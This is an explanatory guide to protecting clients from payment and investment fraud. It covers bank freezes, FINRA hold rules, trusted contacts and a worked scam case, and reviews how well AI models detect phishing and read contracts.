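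A bank that confuses these two tests will release scam payments because the caller passed security, or will keep an honest client locked out because she can't convince a stranger of her reasons for lending money to her brother. If a client understands the specific risk after a proper conversation and still wants to pay, the bank should usually let her, unless it has objective grounds to refuse. The analyst should record what he told her.

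The client should still be able to pay for essentials during a freeze. The bank should let wages and benefits come in, and allow rent, utility and loan payments to recipients she has paid for at least three months, since a thief would gain nothing from those payments. For food and medicine, the bank can allow a small daily sum on a replacement card, or in cash at a branch after she shows identification.

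Allowing clients to spend a small amount each day during a freeze costs little. Suppose the bank freezes 100 accounts for two days, thieves control eight of them, and each client may spend £50 a day. The thieves could take at most £800, which is less than £9 for each of the 92 honest clients who could buy food in the meantime. Where an authority has ordered the freeze or money-laundering law forbids a payment, the bank can't make these exceptions on its own authority, but it can ask for permission on the first day without waiting for the client to complain.

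If the appeal fails, the bank should send the client a written decision with the reasons it may lawfully give and the address of the ombudsman or court that can hear her case next. If the appeal succeeds, the bank should lift the restriction in every system at once, refund any late fees the restriction caused, and mark the alert as a false positive, because otherwise the tool may freeze her account again the following week for the same reason.

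## When an adviser suspects that a client is being deceived

A broker or financial adviser tends to know a client better than a bank's fraud analyst does. He may have known her for twenty years, while the analyst usually first speaks to her when her payment is already on hold. The adviser also often hears of her plan earlier, because she has to sell investments to raise the money. In the United States a sale normally takes a business day to settle, so he tends to have more time than the bank, but he also has more reasons to misjudge her case.

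### What an adviser can find out

A brokerage's monitoring tool can report that a withdrawal is the client's largest in nine years and that she linked the receiving account on Friday, but not why she wants the money. An adviser can ask her and compare her answer with what she said at their last meeting.

The adviser should also ask the client who suggested the withdrawal and how she met them. A solicitor she has used for years and a man in an online investment group call for very different follow-up questions, even if the withdrawals look identical in the records.

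If someone has told a client to lie about the purpose of a withdrawal, that is much stronger evidence of fraud than the size of the withdrawal. A genuine builder, for example, has no reason to ask her to hide where the money is going. She is unlikely to volunteer that she was told to lie, especially if she has already given the false reason. The adviser can make it easier to admit by explaining that criminals often tell people to say the money is for home repairs, and then asking whether anyone has suggested an answer to her.

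Changes in a client's health or household are harder to interpret. Her husband may have handled the money until his recent death, or a new carer may now answer her phone. She may ask the same question three times in one call. An adviser isn't qualified to diagnose dementia, and grief doesn't make a client incapable of managing her savings. These changes are a good reason to speak to her alone and slowly, but they don't show that a particular withdrawal is fraudulent.

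An adviser may talk to each client only once or twice a year, and many clients sell investments online without ringing anyone. The tool monitors every request, so it should prompt the adviser to call the client. The adviser should record the withdrawals he expects so that the tool doesn't flag them.

### Why the adviser should not decide alone

Most advisers see few frauds. Suppose one client in 100 encounters a serious scam each year. An adviser with 150 clients would then see three cases in two years, whereas the fraud analyst in the earlier example saw about two every three days. The adviser may not recognise a scam script that the firm's fraud team heard twice last week, so he should ring the team before reaching a conclusion.

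The adviser's pay is also a problem. If a client has $600,000 with him and pays 1% a year, he earns $6,000 a year from her account. Offending her could cost him all of it, which gives him a reason not to question her story. But he would also lose $1,800 a year if she withdrew $180,000, so he has a reason to find fault with any withdrawal, even a sensible transfer to a cheaper rival. Fraudsters exploit this by telling victims that their broker will call the investment a scam to protect his fees, and the adviser can't simply deny it because he does lose money if the client leaves.

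Sometimes the adviser is the one committing the fraud. Bernard Madoff ran his Ponzi scheme from a registered brokerage, and some of his victims had trusted him for decades. An adviser who steals knows which clients never read their statements and which have no family to ask questions. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, restricts borrowing from clients and generally requires the firm's approval before a broker becomes a client's beneficiary. A tool can check whether several of one adviser's clients have sent money to the same new account. It should send those alerts to the compliance department rather than to the adviser, who could explain them away.

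The adviser should therefore supply the facts, and someone whose pay doesn't depend on the client's account should decide what to do with them.

### The trusted contact

FINRA's Rule 4512 requires brokers to make reasonable efforts to obtain the name of a trusted contact when a client of any age opens a retail account. The firm can call this person if it can't reach the client, worries about her health or suspects that someone is exploiting her. The contact can't trade, withdraw money or make decisions for her, but may know things the firm can't check, such as whether the client's roof needs replacing.

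Most clients have not named a trusted contact. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 42% of investors had one, up from 38% in 2021. Of those without one, 81% didn't recall being asked, and 49% were willing to name somebody. Firms could therefore get many more clients to name a contact by asking again. SIFMA (2026), the brokers' trade body, supports a proposal to let firms ask for an "emergency contact" instead, a term it expects clients to understand better. NASAA (2026), the association of state securities regulators, cites FINRA's finding that some firms didn't explain in writing when they might call the contact.

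Clients should choose this person carefully. A nephew who lives with the client may be the one taking her money, and a husband may believe in the same fake investment. Someone who lives elsewhere and has no stake in the withdrawal is usually a better choice.

### Temporary holds under Rule 2165

FINRA's Rule 2165 has let brokers hold suspicious withdrawals since February 2018. Westlaw Today's *FINRA’s Expansion of Safeguards to Prevent the Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults* reports that FINRA extended the rule to securities transactions in March 2022. A firm can now hold the sale as well as the payment that follows.

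The rule covers clients aged 65 or over, and younger adults who the firm reasonably believes cannot protect their own interests because of an impairment. For it to apply, the firm must also reasonably believe that someone has financially exploited the client, is doing so, has tried to, or will try to. Exploitation includes gaining control of a person's money through deception, so the rule can apply even when the client gives the instruction herself.

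A hold proceeds as follows:

- A supervisor, compliance officer or lawyer at the firm places it. The firm's written procedures must identify by title who has this power.
- The firm immediately starts an internal review of the facts behind its suspicion.
- Within two business days, it notifies everyone authorised to act on the account and the trusted contact, leaving out anyone it can't reach or suspects of involvement.
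- After 15 business days the hold expires, unless the internal review supports the suspicion. In that case the firm can add 10 days.
- After 25 business days it expires, unless the firm has reported the matter to a state authority or a court and still has a reasonable belief. It can then add 30 days.
- After 55 business days, or about 11 weeks, only an authority or a court can prolong it.

Rule 2165 assigns the decision to place a hold to particular staff, so a tool can't place one on its own. A firm that wants software to pause a withdrawal until one of those staff members is free needs another basis, such as a clause in the account agreement. FINRA acknowledges that some firms already use such clauses to hold payments.

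The hold is also optional. Rule 2165 is a safe harbour, so a firm that follows it doesn't breach certain other FINRA rules by delaying the client's instruction. PIABA (2026), an association of lawyers who represent investors, wants an explicit duty to delay when a firm suspects fraud. It notes that most states already require brokers and investment advisers to report suspected exploitation of older people, and authorise them to delay withdrawals. Those state laws matter because Rule 2165 doesn't cover advisory firms that aren't brokers. A duty would help clients whose brokers stay silent to avoid an awkward call. It would also encourage firms to hold any withdrawal that might later look suspicious, which would delay clients who have an ordinary reason to spend their money.

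### Longer holds and younger clients

On 13 August 2026, FINRA asked the SEC to approve two main changes to its rules on holds. The first would allow three more extensions of 30 business days under Rule 2165, provided that the firm still has a reasonable belief of exploitation and keeps asking the authority for updates but gets no response. The second, a new Rule 2166, would allow a shorter delay for any adult client, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* (2026). Congress has also passed a bill that lets mutual funds, which some investors buy directly without a broker, pause redemptions. *Senate passes elder fraud bill letting mutual funds pause redemptions* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the Senate approved it unanimously on 18 November and that it awaits the President's signature.

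| Measure | Status | Clients covered | Longest hold without an outside extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 2165 | In force | 65 or over, or impaired adults | 55 business days (11 weeks) |
| Amended Rule 2165 | Proposed to the SEC | The same | 145 business days (29 weeks) |
| Rule 2166 | Proposed to the SEC | Anyone aged 18 or over | 10 business days (2 weeks) |
| Financial Exploitation Prevention Act | Passed by Congress | Fund investors aged 65 or over, or impaired adults | 25 business days (5 weeks) |

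The argument for longer holds is that investigations are slow. In a 2020 FINRA survey, 53% of responding firms had been unable to resolve a matter involving a withdrawal within 25 business days. Adult protective services are the state and local agencies that investigate abuse of vulnerable adults, and their association told FINRA that some financial cases take more than a year.

InvestmentNews reports that Chris Iacovella of the American Securities Association, an industry group, objects to "months-long freezes" for investors who have done nothing wrong. The conditions for the new extensions support his concern, because an agency's failure to answer could keep a client from her money for another 18 weeks, though it is not evidence either way about whether she is a victim. A fairer condition would be new evidence of exploitation, or an application to a court that can hear her side.

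Two weeks is easier to defend, because it gives the firm time to reach the client and perhaps meet her in person. But the January version of Rule 2166 allowed only five business days, and even a short delay has drawbacks. Yon (2026), writing as an individual investor in *Comments on Regulatory Notice 26-02 (Proposed Rule Revisions)*, fears "unjustified interference". FINRA accepts that clients may miss opportunities, resent the loss of autonomy or move their accounts, and admits it can't estimate how large these effects would be.

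### Advisers in Britain and the EU

British advisers have no equivalent of Rule 2165 that would let them hold a client's money for 11 weeks. Many don't hold their clients' investments, so an investment platform or pension provider carries out the sale. The adviser can refuse to arrange it, warn the client and alert the platform. The Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail clients. The regulator's guidance gives the example of a client who falls for a scam because a firm's controls were inadequate, so the duty gives advisers a reason to act on a suspicion.

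Pension transfers have stronger protection. Since November 2021, a member can lose her statutory right to transfer if the scheme finds a "red flag", such as signs that someone has pressured her. If it finds an "amber flag", such as a high-risk or unregulated investment, she must first attend a guidance session with MoneyHelper, a government-backed service, where she talks to someone who earns nothing from her choice. She can then go ahead with the transfer.

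EU investment law (MiFID II) requires firms to act honestly, fairly and professionally in their clients' best interests, and to carry out orders promptly. It gives them no general power to hold an older client's withdrawal. In both Britain and the EU, the bank that sends the money may therefore be the first firm with a clear legal power to delay the payment.

### When a warned client still insists

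Suppose the client is healthy and understands investments. Her adviser has told her exactly why he thinks the scheme is a fraud, and she still wants to pay.

The first argument for letting the client go ahead is that the money is hers. Adults may give their savings to a church, lend them to an unreliable son or put them all into one cryptocurrency without an adviser's approval. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 forbids treating people as unable to make a decision merely because the decision is unwise. The adviser may also be wrong. And if firms overrule clients too readily, clients will hide their plans or move to a firm that asks no questions.

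The argument for stopping a deceived client's payment is that she hasn't chosen what is about to happen. She wants to buy an investment that pays an income, but the investment doesn't exist. Stopping the payment therefore serves her aim, unlike stopping a gift she wanted to make to her son.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill describes a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may seize him without really infringing his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, Mill thought the man should hear the warning and then decide for himself. When a client and an adviser disagree about a suspected scam, they largely disagree about which of these cases applies. The client says she is only taking a risk, while the adviser says she is certain to lose her money.

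A client's insistence on investing shows how much she trusts the person offering the scheme, but it is no evidence that the scheme exists. The firm has to look at the facts behind its suspicion. If the investment is real but reckless, the firm should warn her and let her proceed. If the evidence points to fraud, a short hold is justified even against her wishes, because a mistaken hold would only delay her, while a fraudulent payment would lose her savings. A court or public authority should decide on any long hold, since the firm would otherwise be overruling her on its own judgement for months.

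When a hold ends without proof of deception, the firm should ask the client to explain in her own words what the firm believes will happen to the money. British guidance on "insistent clients", who want to act against their adviser's recommendation, suggests recording a similar acknowledgement. A signed disclaimer would protect the firm more than the client. If she can only repeat that the return is guaranteed, she hasn't taken in the warning and the adviser should explain it again.

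### Singapore's police orders

In Singapore, the police decide whether to restrict a suspected victim's bank account. In more than four in five scams reported there in 2024, the victims made the transfers themselves, and some refused to believe banks, relatives and police officers who tried to stop them. Under the Protection from Scams Act 2025, in force since 1 July 2025, the police can order banks to restrict a person's account if they reasonably believe that the person will send money to a scammer. An order can block transfers, cash withdrawals and new borrowing. The Act protects adults of any age.

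The law has several safeguards:

- The police may use an order only as a last resort, after other attempts to convince the person have failed.
- An order lasts up to 30 days. The police can extend it up to five times, by 30 days each time, which makes a maximum of about 26 weeks.
- The person can ask the police for access to money for living expenses and bills.
- She can appeal to the Commissioner of Police, whose decision is final.

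A police officer earns no fee from the account, so does not share the adviser's main conflict of interest. The appeal is a weaker safeguard because it goes to the head of the organisation that made the order. The restriction applies only to bank accounts, so a determined victim may still borrow from friends or sell jewellery.

The law's effect is hard to judge from national figures. Reported scam losses in Singapore had already fallen by about an eighth in the first half of 2025, before the police could issue any orders, so a further fall wouldn't prove that the orders work. The number of orders shows only how often the police use the power. A better test would be to follow people after their orders end and count how many still pay the scammer.

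### Does training staff help?

In the six-month BankSafe comparison mentioned earlier, trained branch employees saved about 16 times as much money as untrained ones, but such a ratio can depend on very few cases. Suppose each group stops ten frauds of $2,000, and the trained group also stops one of $300,000. The trained group has saved 16 times as much, $320,000 against $20,000, by stopping one more fraud. Losses among older Americans are about this uneven. Only 6% of the older victims who reported fraud in 2025 had lost $100,000 or more, but they accounted for 70% of the reported losses, according to FTC figures in UA.News' *US Congress approves bill to protect older investors*. A single case may not have produced the BankSafe result, but a firm can't tell from the ratio alone how many more frauds its trained staff would catch.

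Unlike advisers, branch employees meet clients who have already filled in the withdrawal slip, and they usually earn nothing from the balance. Training may teach an adviser to recognise a scam without making him more willing to challenge a client who pays him $6,000 a year.

A brokerage could test staff training by giving it to half its offices, chosen at random, and comparing them with the rest for a year. It should count the confirmed frauds each group stopped, the frauds that got through and the genuine withdrawals staff delayed. It can cap the money saved in each case at, say, $50,000, so that one very large fraud doesn't dominate the comparison.

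### A $180,000 withdrawal for a "guaranteed" scheme

Ruth is 71 and has $600,000 at a brokerage. On a Monday, she goes online to sell $180,000 of it and send the proceeds to a company she has never paid. The AI tool flags the request because it is her largest withdrawal in nine years and she added the company's account on Friday. It pauses the request, as her account agreement allows, and alerts her adviser and the fraud team.

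The adviser calls Ruth on the number the firm has had for years. She says she is renovating her kitchen. He mentions that criminals often suggest that answer and asks whether anyone suggested it to her. After a pause, she tells him about an investment group on a messaging app whose "mentor" guarantees 3% a month, or about 43% a year compounded. She has already sent $5,000 from her bank and received $400 back, which convinced her. The offer closes on Friday, and the mentor has asked her not to tell her family.

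The client is alert, understands every question and insists on withdrawing the money. The adviser tells her that he would lose $1,800 a year in fees if she did, so a colleague with no stake in her account will decide.

At noon a compliance officer places a hold under Rule 2165. Ruth qualifies by age, so the officer doesn't need to assess her health. He bases the hold on the guaranteed return, the false reason she was told to give, the secrecy and the deadline. Her usual monthly withdrawal of $2,500 continues, because nobody suspects that it involves fraud.

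The officer also has to decide whether to stop the sale or only the payment. If he stops the sale and the market falls by 5%, Ruth's $180,000 of investments will lose $9,000 while she waits. If he lets the sale through and holds the cash, she may owe tax on a sale she would never have made without the mentor. He stops the sale and tells her she can still sell if she simply wants to be out of the market.

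The firm records Ruth's request, the grounds for the hold, the officer's name and title, the notices it sends and the findings of its internal review. By Wednesday it has notified Ruth and her daughter, who is her trusted contact. A second employee checks the company's documents and finds that it has no licence. The firm reports the case to the state securities regulator and adult protective services.

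The following week the adviser suggests that Ruth ask for her $5,000 back. A refund wouldn't have proved that the scheme was genuine, since a fraudster would return $5,000 to obtain $180,000. But the mentor demands $900 in "tax" first, and Ruth stops believing him. On Thursday, eight business days after the hold began, she cancels the withdrawal and the officer lifts the hold. She has lost $4,600. The firm marks the alert as a confirmed fraud so that the tool can flag other clients who try to pay the same company. The adviser warns Ruth that someone may soon ring and offer to recover her money for a fee.

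If Ruth had kept insisting, the firm could have kept the hold in place for up to 11 weeks, as long as its review and report met the conditions. Unless an authority or court had extended the hold by then, the firm would have lost the protection of Rule 2165 and would normally have had to carry out her order. If she had been 64 and in good health, the firm could not have used the rule.

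## Checking messages, links and contracts for a client

Ruth's adviser learned of the investment group only after she had asked to sell her investments. Other clients ask earlier, forwarding an email, a link or a contract to find out whether it is genuine before they arrange any payment. A correct answer at this stage can prevent the whole loss, but the tool has no payment to score, only the text and whatever it can look up about the sender.

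### How a tool judges a message

Suppose the client who owes her builder £9,000 receives his invoice by email, with a new account number on it. A tool can check the email in four ways:

- Sender authentication. The mail server looks up which machines may send email for the builder's domain (the part of his address after the @ sign) and checks a digital signature. This exposes a stranger who has simply typed the builder's address into the "from" line.
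- Link and domain checks. The software follows shortened links to their real destination and compares it with lists of fraudulent sites. It also looks for domains that are only days old or differ by one letter from a familiar name.
- A learned classifier. It scores emails much as a fraud model scores payments.
- A language model. It reads the message and can pick up a request that doesn't fit the sender. Winokur, Treiman and colleagues (2026), in *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)*, give the example of an IT department that asks for payroll information.

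All four can miss the same email. If a thief has broken into the builder's mailbox, the thief's invoice comes from the right address, needs no link and can copy the wording of the builder's last invoice. Authentication shows which domain an email came from, not whether the sender is honest, so a fraudster who registers a similar domain also passes.

A fraudster can also write text meant to mislead any model that reads it, so a model's verdict alone should never release a payment.

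### Quarantine and the question "is this real?"

A mail filter can quarantine an email, moving it to a holding area before the recipient sees it. This decision suits a tool because staff can't read every email first, but they can release one that the filter stopped by mistake. The recipient needs a regular list of quarantined emails, because it may include a solicitor's message about tomorrow's house purchase.

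A client who asks whether a message is real already has doubts about it, and those doubts protect her. If the tool wrongly labels the message genuine, she loses that protection and may pay with more confidence than if she had never asked. The tool should therefore warn her at a lower risk score than a filter would need to quarantine the message, and it must be able to return "can't tell" as an answer.

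The tool also often has less evidence in her case. A screenshot hides the link's real address, and an ordinary forwarded email drops most of the sender's technical details. The firm should ask her to forward the original email as an attachment.

### How well language models spot phishing

*Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 200 emails, 20 of which were phishing. With brief instructions, GPT-4o caught all 20, but about a quarter of the emails it flagged were legitimate. Claude Sonnet 4 caught 16, and 16% of its flags were false. When asked to analyse each email step by step, Claude caught all 20, but its share of false flags rose to about 24%. The wording of the instructions can therefore change how readily a model flags emails, even if nobody at the firm intended that. Small differences between these results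 mean little because some of the published figures can't be exact. A recall of 97.5%, for example, would mean catching 19.5 of the 20 phishing emails.

The models did worse in other languages. Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged 2.4% of genuine emails in English but an average of 24.1% after translation into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi. Awkward translation may explain part of the rise. Still, a bank whose clients write in several languages should test its tool in each of them, because it may wrongly flag genuine messages more often in some languages than in others.

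Accuracy is as poor a guide here as it is for payments. In *Enhancing Phishing Email Identification with Large Language Models* (2025), the model Gemma2-9b was 95% accurate but flagged 15% of genuine emails as phishing. Both figures can be true only if fewer than a third of the test emails were genuine, a much smaller share than in an ordinary inbox.

Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to a client's question in *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*. They collected 2,742 messages and screenshots, many from a Reddit forum where people ask "Is this a scam?" The best model with simple instructions, listed in the paper as ChatGPT 4o1, caught 92% of the scams but correctly identified only 58% of the harmless items.

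Human labellers couldn't classify 802 of the items, or 29%, without more information, such as the sender's address. The same model labelled only 23% of those as uncertain and gave a definite answer for the rest. Another model, GPT-4 Turbo, recognised 79% of the uncertain items when it had to set out the best argument on each side first, but it then caught only 64% of the scams and cleared 18% of the harmless items. A firm that wants a tool to flag uncertain items therefore needs staff to review them.

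More evidence didn't reliably help. When the researchers added safety ratings for the links, GPT-4o's recall fell from 88% to 49%, perhaps because the model treated a good rating for one link as a sign that the whole message was safe. That would be a serious weakness, because many scam messages link to a real bank or a well-known chat service.

Training a model for the task can help a great deal, at least on familiar scams. In *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), a Korean study of phone scams, general commercial models had an average false positive rate of 24%, compared with 2% for small models trained on such calls. But Topcuoglu and colleagues trained a small classifier that scored 0.59 on their own test items (where 1 is perfect) and only 0.39 on nearly 60,000 items from a security company. A large language model without special training scored about 0.6 on both sets. A specialised tool therefore needs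 retesting whenever the scams change.

Newer models have replaced most of those tested and may well do better, but even they can't check a sender's address if the screenshot cuts it off.

### Leaving the decision to the recipient

People don't reliably spot phishing, partly because harmless emails can contain the same warning signs. Winokur and colleagues paired harmless workplace emails with phishing emails on the same subject, such as a payroll change. Some of the harmless ones also had links, generic greetings or deadlines. Participants' judgements varied even though they had taken a short training module before sorting the emails. A busy client would probably do worse, because the participants knew to look for phishing.

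Personal details make phishing harder to spot. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), 70 people rated how suspicious emails seemed. On average, they found AI-written phishing emails, tailored using the target's social media, less suspicious than genuine emails. Participants who saw older phishing emails from an industry archive could tell them from genuine ones.

The largest of these studies, *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025), followed 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, an American hospital group, for eight months in 2023. The employer sent each of them a simulated phishing email once a month. Employees who clicked the link saw a training page, except those in a randomly chosen control group, who saw an error message.

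By the end, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. The trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's, which averaged about 14% across the ten emails. The choice of email mattered far more than the training. Under 2% clicked on a request to reset an Outlook password, but 31% clicked on a supposed change to the holiday policy. Employees who had recently taken the annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

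One explanation is that few people used the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds. Employees who completed an interactive version were 19% less likely to click later, though they may have been more careful to begin with. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) reports a similar failure. Their earlier poster, *Does Phishing Training Work?* (2025), describes a study of about 4,000 people at a financial technology company, a setting closer to a bank.

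The hospital trial also produced some accidental evidence for quarantine. Staff had set the mail filter to let the simulated emails through, but in two of the months they made a settings mistake that caused the filter to quarantine nearly all of those sent to one control subgroup. This suggests that many of the clicks in the trial happened only because the employer had switched off a defence. The quarantined share isn't a measured detection rate, though, since a filter may recognise a training company's emails more easily than a criminal's.

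Clicking a phishing link doesn't always lead to a loss, because some people notice the fraud before they pay. Others may recognise phishing and still click, share information or pay, as *SoK* (2025), a review of research on AI-written phishing, points out. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* recommends defences that work after a click, such as two-factor authentication and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct site. These protect a client's login but don't stop her from making a fraudulent payment herself.

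### What "no problem found" leaves open

Suppose clients submit 1,000 messages, of which 100 are phishing. The tool has a recall of 95% and wrongly flags 3% of the genuine messages:

- phishing flagged = 95% of 100 = 95
- genuine messages flagged = 3% of 900 = 27
- flagged in all = 122, of which 78% are phishing
- cleared = 1,000 − 122 = 878, of which 5 are phishing

A message that the tool has cleared has about a 1 in 176 chance of being phishing. Whether that is low enough depends on what the message asks for. If it asks for £9,000, the average loss from trusting the verdict is about £51, while a ten-minute telephone call costs £5 of staff time, so the call is worth making. If the message only wishes the client a happy birthday and contains no link, nobody needs to check further.

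The risk also depends on who submits the messages, because people tend to ask about the ones that worry them. Of the Reddit posts that Topcuoglu and colleagues kept, 56% were scams and only 9% were clearly harmless. If 600 of the 1,000 messages were phishing, the same tool would clear 418 and be wrong about 30 of them, or 1 in 14. A supplier's claim that "99% of cleared messages are safe" may therefore be true for a whole inbox but not for the messages clients send in.

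### What to tell the client

The firm should avoid the word "safe", because the tool has checked only the message, not the person behind it. It should also avoid calling every flagged message a scam, since 27 of the 122 flags in the example were wrong.

| Result | Wording | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Matches a confirmed fraud | "This is a known scam. Don't click, reply or pay." | Ask whether she has already clicked, shared a password or paid. If so, the bank protects her account first |
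| Signs of fraud | "This may be fraud, because the address isn't the one your builder normally uses." | She does nothing until a member of staff has checked with the builder |
| Not enough evidence | "We can't tell from this screenshot, because it doesn't show the sender's address." | She sends the original, and a person reviews it |
| No warning signs | "We found no warning signs, but we haven't confirmed who sent this." | If it asks for money, a password or new bank details, somebody rings the supposed sender first |

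The reason a tool gives for a warning matters as much as the warning itself. *Beyond Detection* (2026) notes that a model may warn a user for the wrong reason, or identify the danger without recommending anything that would protect her. If the tool flags a spelling mistake when the real problem is the account number, the fraudster can apologise for the mistake and continue the fraud.

A warning can also tell the client what to expect next. In *SCRIPTMIND*, participants went through a simulated scam call, and those who saw predictions of the caller's next lines stayed the most suspicious. All participants had been told in advance that the call might be fraudulent, so the effect may be weaker on a real victim. Even so, adding a sentence such as "He will probably ask you to keep this from your bank" takes little effort.

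Many clients will have used a consumer scam checker before they ask anyone. WTOP's *Do artificial intelligence detection apps really work on scam messages?* (2026) criticises specialised apps that give a vague "safe or unsafe" score without reasons, and recommends a general chatbot instead. But *Can you trust AI?*, from the British consumer group Which?, found frequent mistakes in six AI tools' answers to 40 everyday questions about money, law, health and consumer rights. Those mistakes are a reason not to treat a chatbot's fluent answer as confirmation, although the test didn't measure scam detection.

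Checkers also differ in how much information they can access. A client can paste one suspicious text into a chatbot, whereas some of the apps behind Bitdefender's Scam Copilot need access to her notifications or messages, according to Tom's Guide's *I tried 3 AI-powered scam detectors to help keep me safe online*. A checker with wider access may catch a message she would never have questioned, but it leaves her with less privacy. She should not give either kind her passwords, passcodes or account numbers.

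Money Wellness, a British debt advice service, suggests running a doubtful website through a checker such as Ask Silver and then confirming that the company is properly registered. This order is sensible because a match with a known scam makes the second check unnecessary. A clean result doesn't show whether the company is properly registered, which is the more important question.

### What a tool can do with a contract

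A contract tool does three separate jobs. It extracts terms, compares them with a standard, and searches for warning signs.

To extract terms from a contract, the firm gives a language model the whole document and a list of questions, such as when the contract renews and how either side can end it. The model returns the sentences that answer each question, or reports that there is no such clause. *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* (2026) describes this as help for a reviewer, who inspects the sentences, not as legal advice.

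The firm needs a written standard to compare the contract with, for example that a client must be able to withdraw her money within 30 days. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests this kind of comparison on 50 contracts, each paired with one of four company policies. The tool must give an overall verdict, list the violations and put clauses that are too ambiguous to judge on a separate list for review. An adviser should insist on this separate list, because otherwise the tool has to present its guesses as findings.

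The search for fraud should cover at least these signs:

- Guaranteed returns, particularly high ones such as the 3% a month that Ruth's "mentor" offered.
- Blocked withdrawals, including a right for the seller to delay payment as long as he likes, or a fee or "tax" that the client must pay before she gets her own money back.
- A seller who gives no registration number, or whose number belongs to a firm with another name.
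- Bank details that differ from those on earlier invoices, or an account in the name of somebody who isn't a party to the contract.

Most of these signs can have an innocent explanation. Property funds may restrict withdrawals because buildings take time to sell, and builders sometimes change banks. The tool should quote the clause and leave the explanation to a person. Ordinary software that compares the two account numbers digit by digit is better than a language model for checking bank details.

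### Missed clauses and invented ones

*ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on questions about 41 types of clause in 102 contracts. The four commercial models wrongly answered "no related clause" at rates between 1.1% and 7.2%, compared with 30.6% for one small open model. Among the commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the fewest such answers but scored lower overall than GPT-4.1, probably because it more often returned text when the contract had no relevant clause. Another small open model, Gemma 3 4B, never wrongly gave that answer, but its overall score was among the lowest.

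*LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, 2026) measured how often AI models miss clauses and how often they invent them, using 510 contracts. GPT-5.2 missed 11.6% of the clauses that were present and invented 11.8% of those that were absent. Gemini 3 Flash missed 4.5% but invented 19.1%. A typical contract in this set contains about a third of the 41 clause types, so GPT-5.2 would miss one or two clauses per contract and invent about three. Gemini 3 Flash would miss roughly one clause in every two contracts and invent about five in each.

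For a client about to sign a contract, it is usually worse for an AI tool to miss a clause than to invent one. If the tool has to quote its source, an adviser can catch an invented clause in a minute, but nothing on the screen points to a missed one. A firm should therefore prefer the model that misses fewer clauses, require a quotation for every finding, and have a person search the contract for any essential term the tool reports as absent.

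In a separate test, Yadav and Gurugubelli had a model challenge each finding and defend it only with quotations from the contract. This reduced invented clauses by 45%, which saves the reviewer some time.

Even when a model finds the right clause, it may get the content wrong. The same researchers counted errors, such as a missing exception, in about half of the answers where the model had found the clause. Another language model marked the answers under strict rules, so the overall error rate is uncertain, and the differences between topics are more useful. Answers about amounts and obligations contained errors 65% to 74% of the time, compared with 29% to 35% for answers about dates. An adviser with little time should first check what the client must pay and do.

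In *A Few Good Clauses*, Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) tested somewhat newer models on 24 contracts that lawyers had annotated. Claude Opus 4.6 found 86% of the items, and 78% of its answers were right. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 90% and 69%. The researchers' own company's product scored slightly higher overall, but the test was small, with a single run per contract. The scoring could also mark a correct date as wrong because of its format, so the true error rates may be lower.

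Finding a clause is easier than working out what it means for the client. In *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5, one of the strongest models available, reviewed clauses from Japanese model contracts and raised only 47.8% of the points on a checklist drawn from the official commentary. Many of those points concerned problems particular to start-ups, which a general adviser might also miss.

AI models can also misread a contract that doesn't mention the matter in question. *A Benchmark for Gap and Overlap Analysis* (2026) tested models on whether a claim would succeed, using 58 scenarios for each of ten contracts. When a contract had no clause on the matter, the models often treated that as grounds for refusal. A client who asks whether she can leave an investment early needs to know whether the contract forbids it or doesn't mention it, because the law may fill the gap in her favour.

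In early 2025, Vals AI compared four legal AI tools with a group of lawyers on some of this work. The lawyers scored 79.7% at redlining (marking changes to a draft), higher than the tools, but the tools did better at extracting data, according to LawNext's *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First of Its Kind Benchmark Study* (2025). Models have improved since then, but later results on extraction and judgement fit the same pattern.

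### A sound contract from a dishonest seller

Liu, Yadav and Lincoln used only contracts from companies' filings with the US securities regulator. The tests therefore measure how well a model reads a genuine agreement, not how often it would recognise a fraudulent one. In many cases it couldn't, because a criminal can copy a real fund's contract word for word and change only the account number. The client would then lose her money even though every clause had passed the check.

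Whether the seller is honest is a fact outside the document, so somebody has to look outside it. For an investment, the adviser should:

1. Open the regulator's register from its own website, not through a link in the contract. In Britain this is the FCA's Financial Services Register. In the United States, FINRA's BrokerCheck covers brokers and the SEC has a similar search for advisers.
2. Check that the firm has permission to sell this type of investment. An entry in the ordinary company register shows only that a company exists.
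3. Compare the firm's name, address, website and telephone number with those in the contract. Criminals often borrow the name and registration number of a real firm and add their own contact details.
4. Ring the firm on the number in the register and ask whether it issued this contract.

A tool can do the first three steps quickly and save copies of what it found. A person should make the phone call, because the answer may raise a new question, such as why the named salesman left two years ago.

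The builder isn't on any financial register, so the client or her adviser should ring him on a number she used before the invoice arrived. They shouldn't use the phone number on the invoice, since a fraudster would have put his own there. The caller should ask the builder to read out his account number instead of reading it to him, because he might be distracted and say "yes" to the wrong one.

A video call from the builder is no substitute for calling a known number, because the client would have to judge whether the face and voice are real. *Realistic deepfakes leave people at the 'mercy of scammers'* (Fox, 2026) describes a Which? experiment in which 514 adults watched real and AI-generated videos. Seven in ten misidentified at least one. This doesn't mean that people are usually wrong, but one mistake can be enough for a client to be defrauded.

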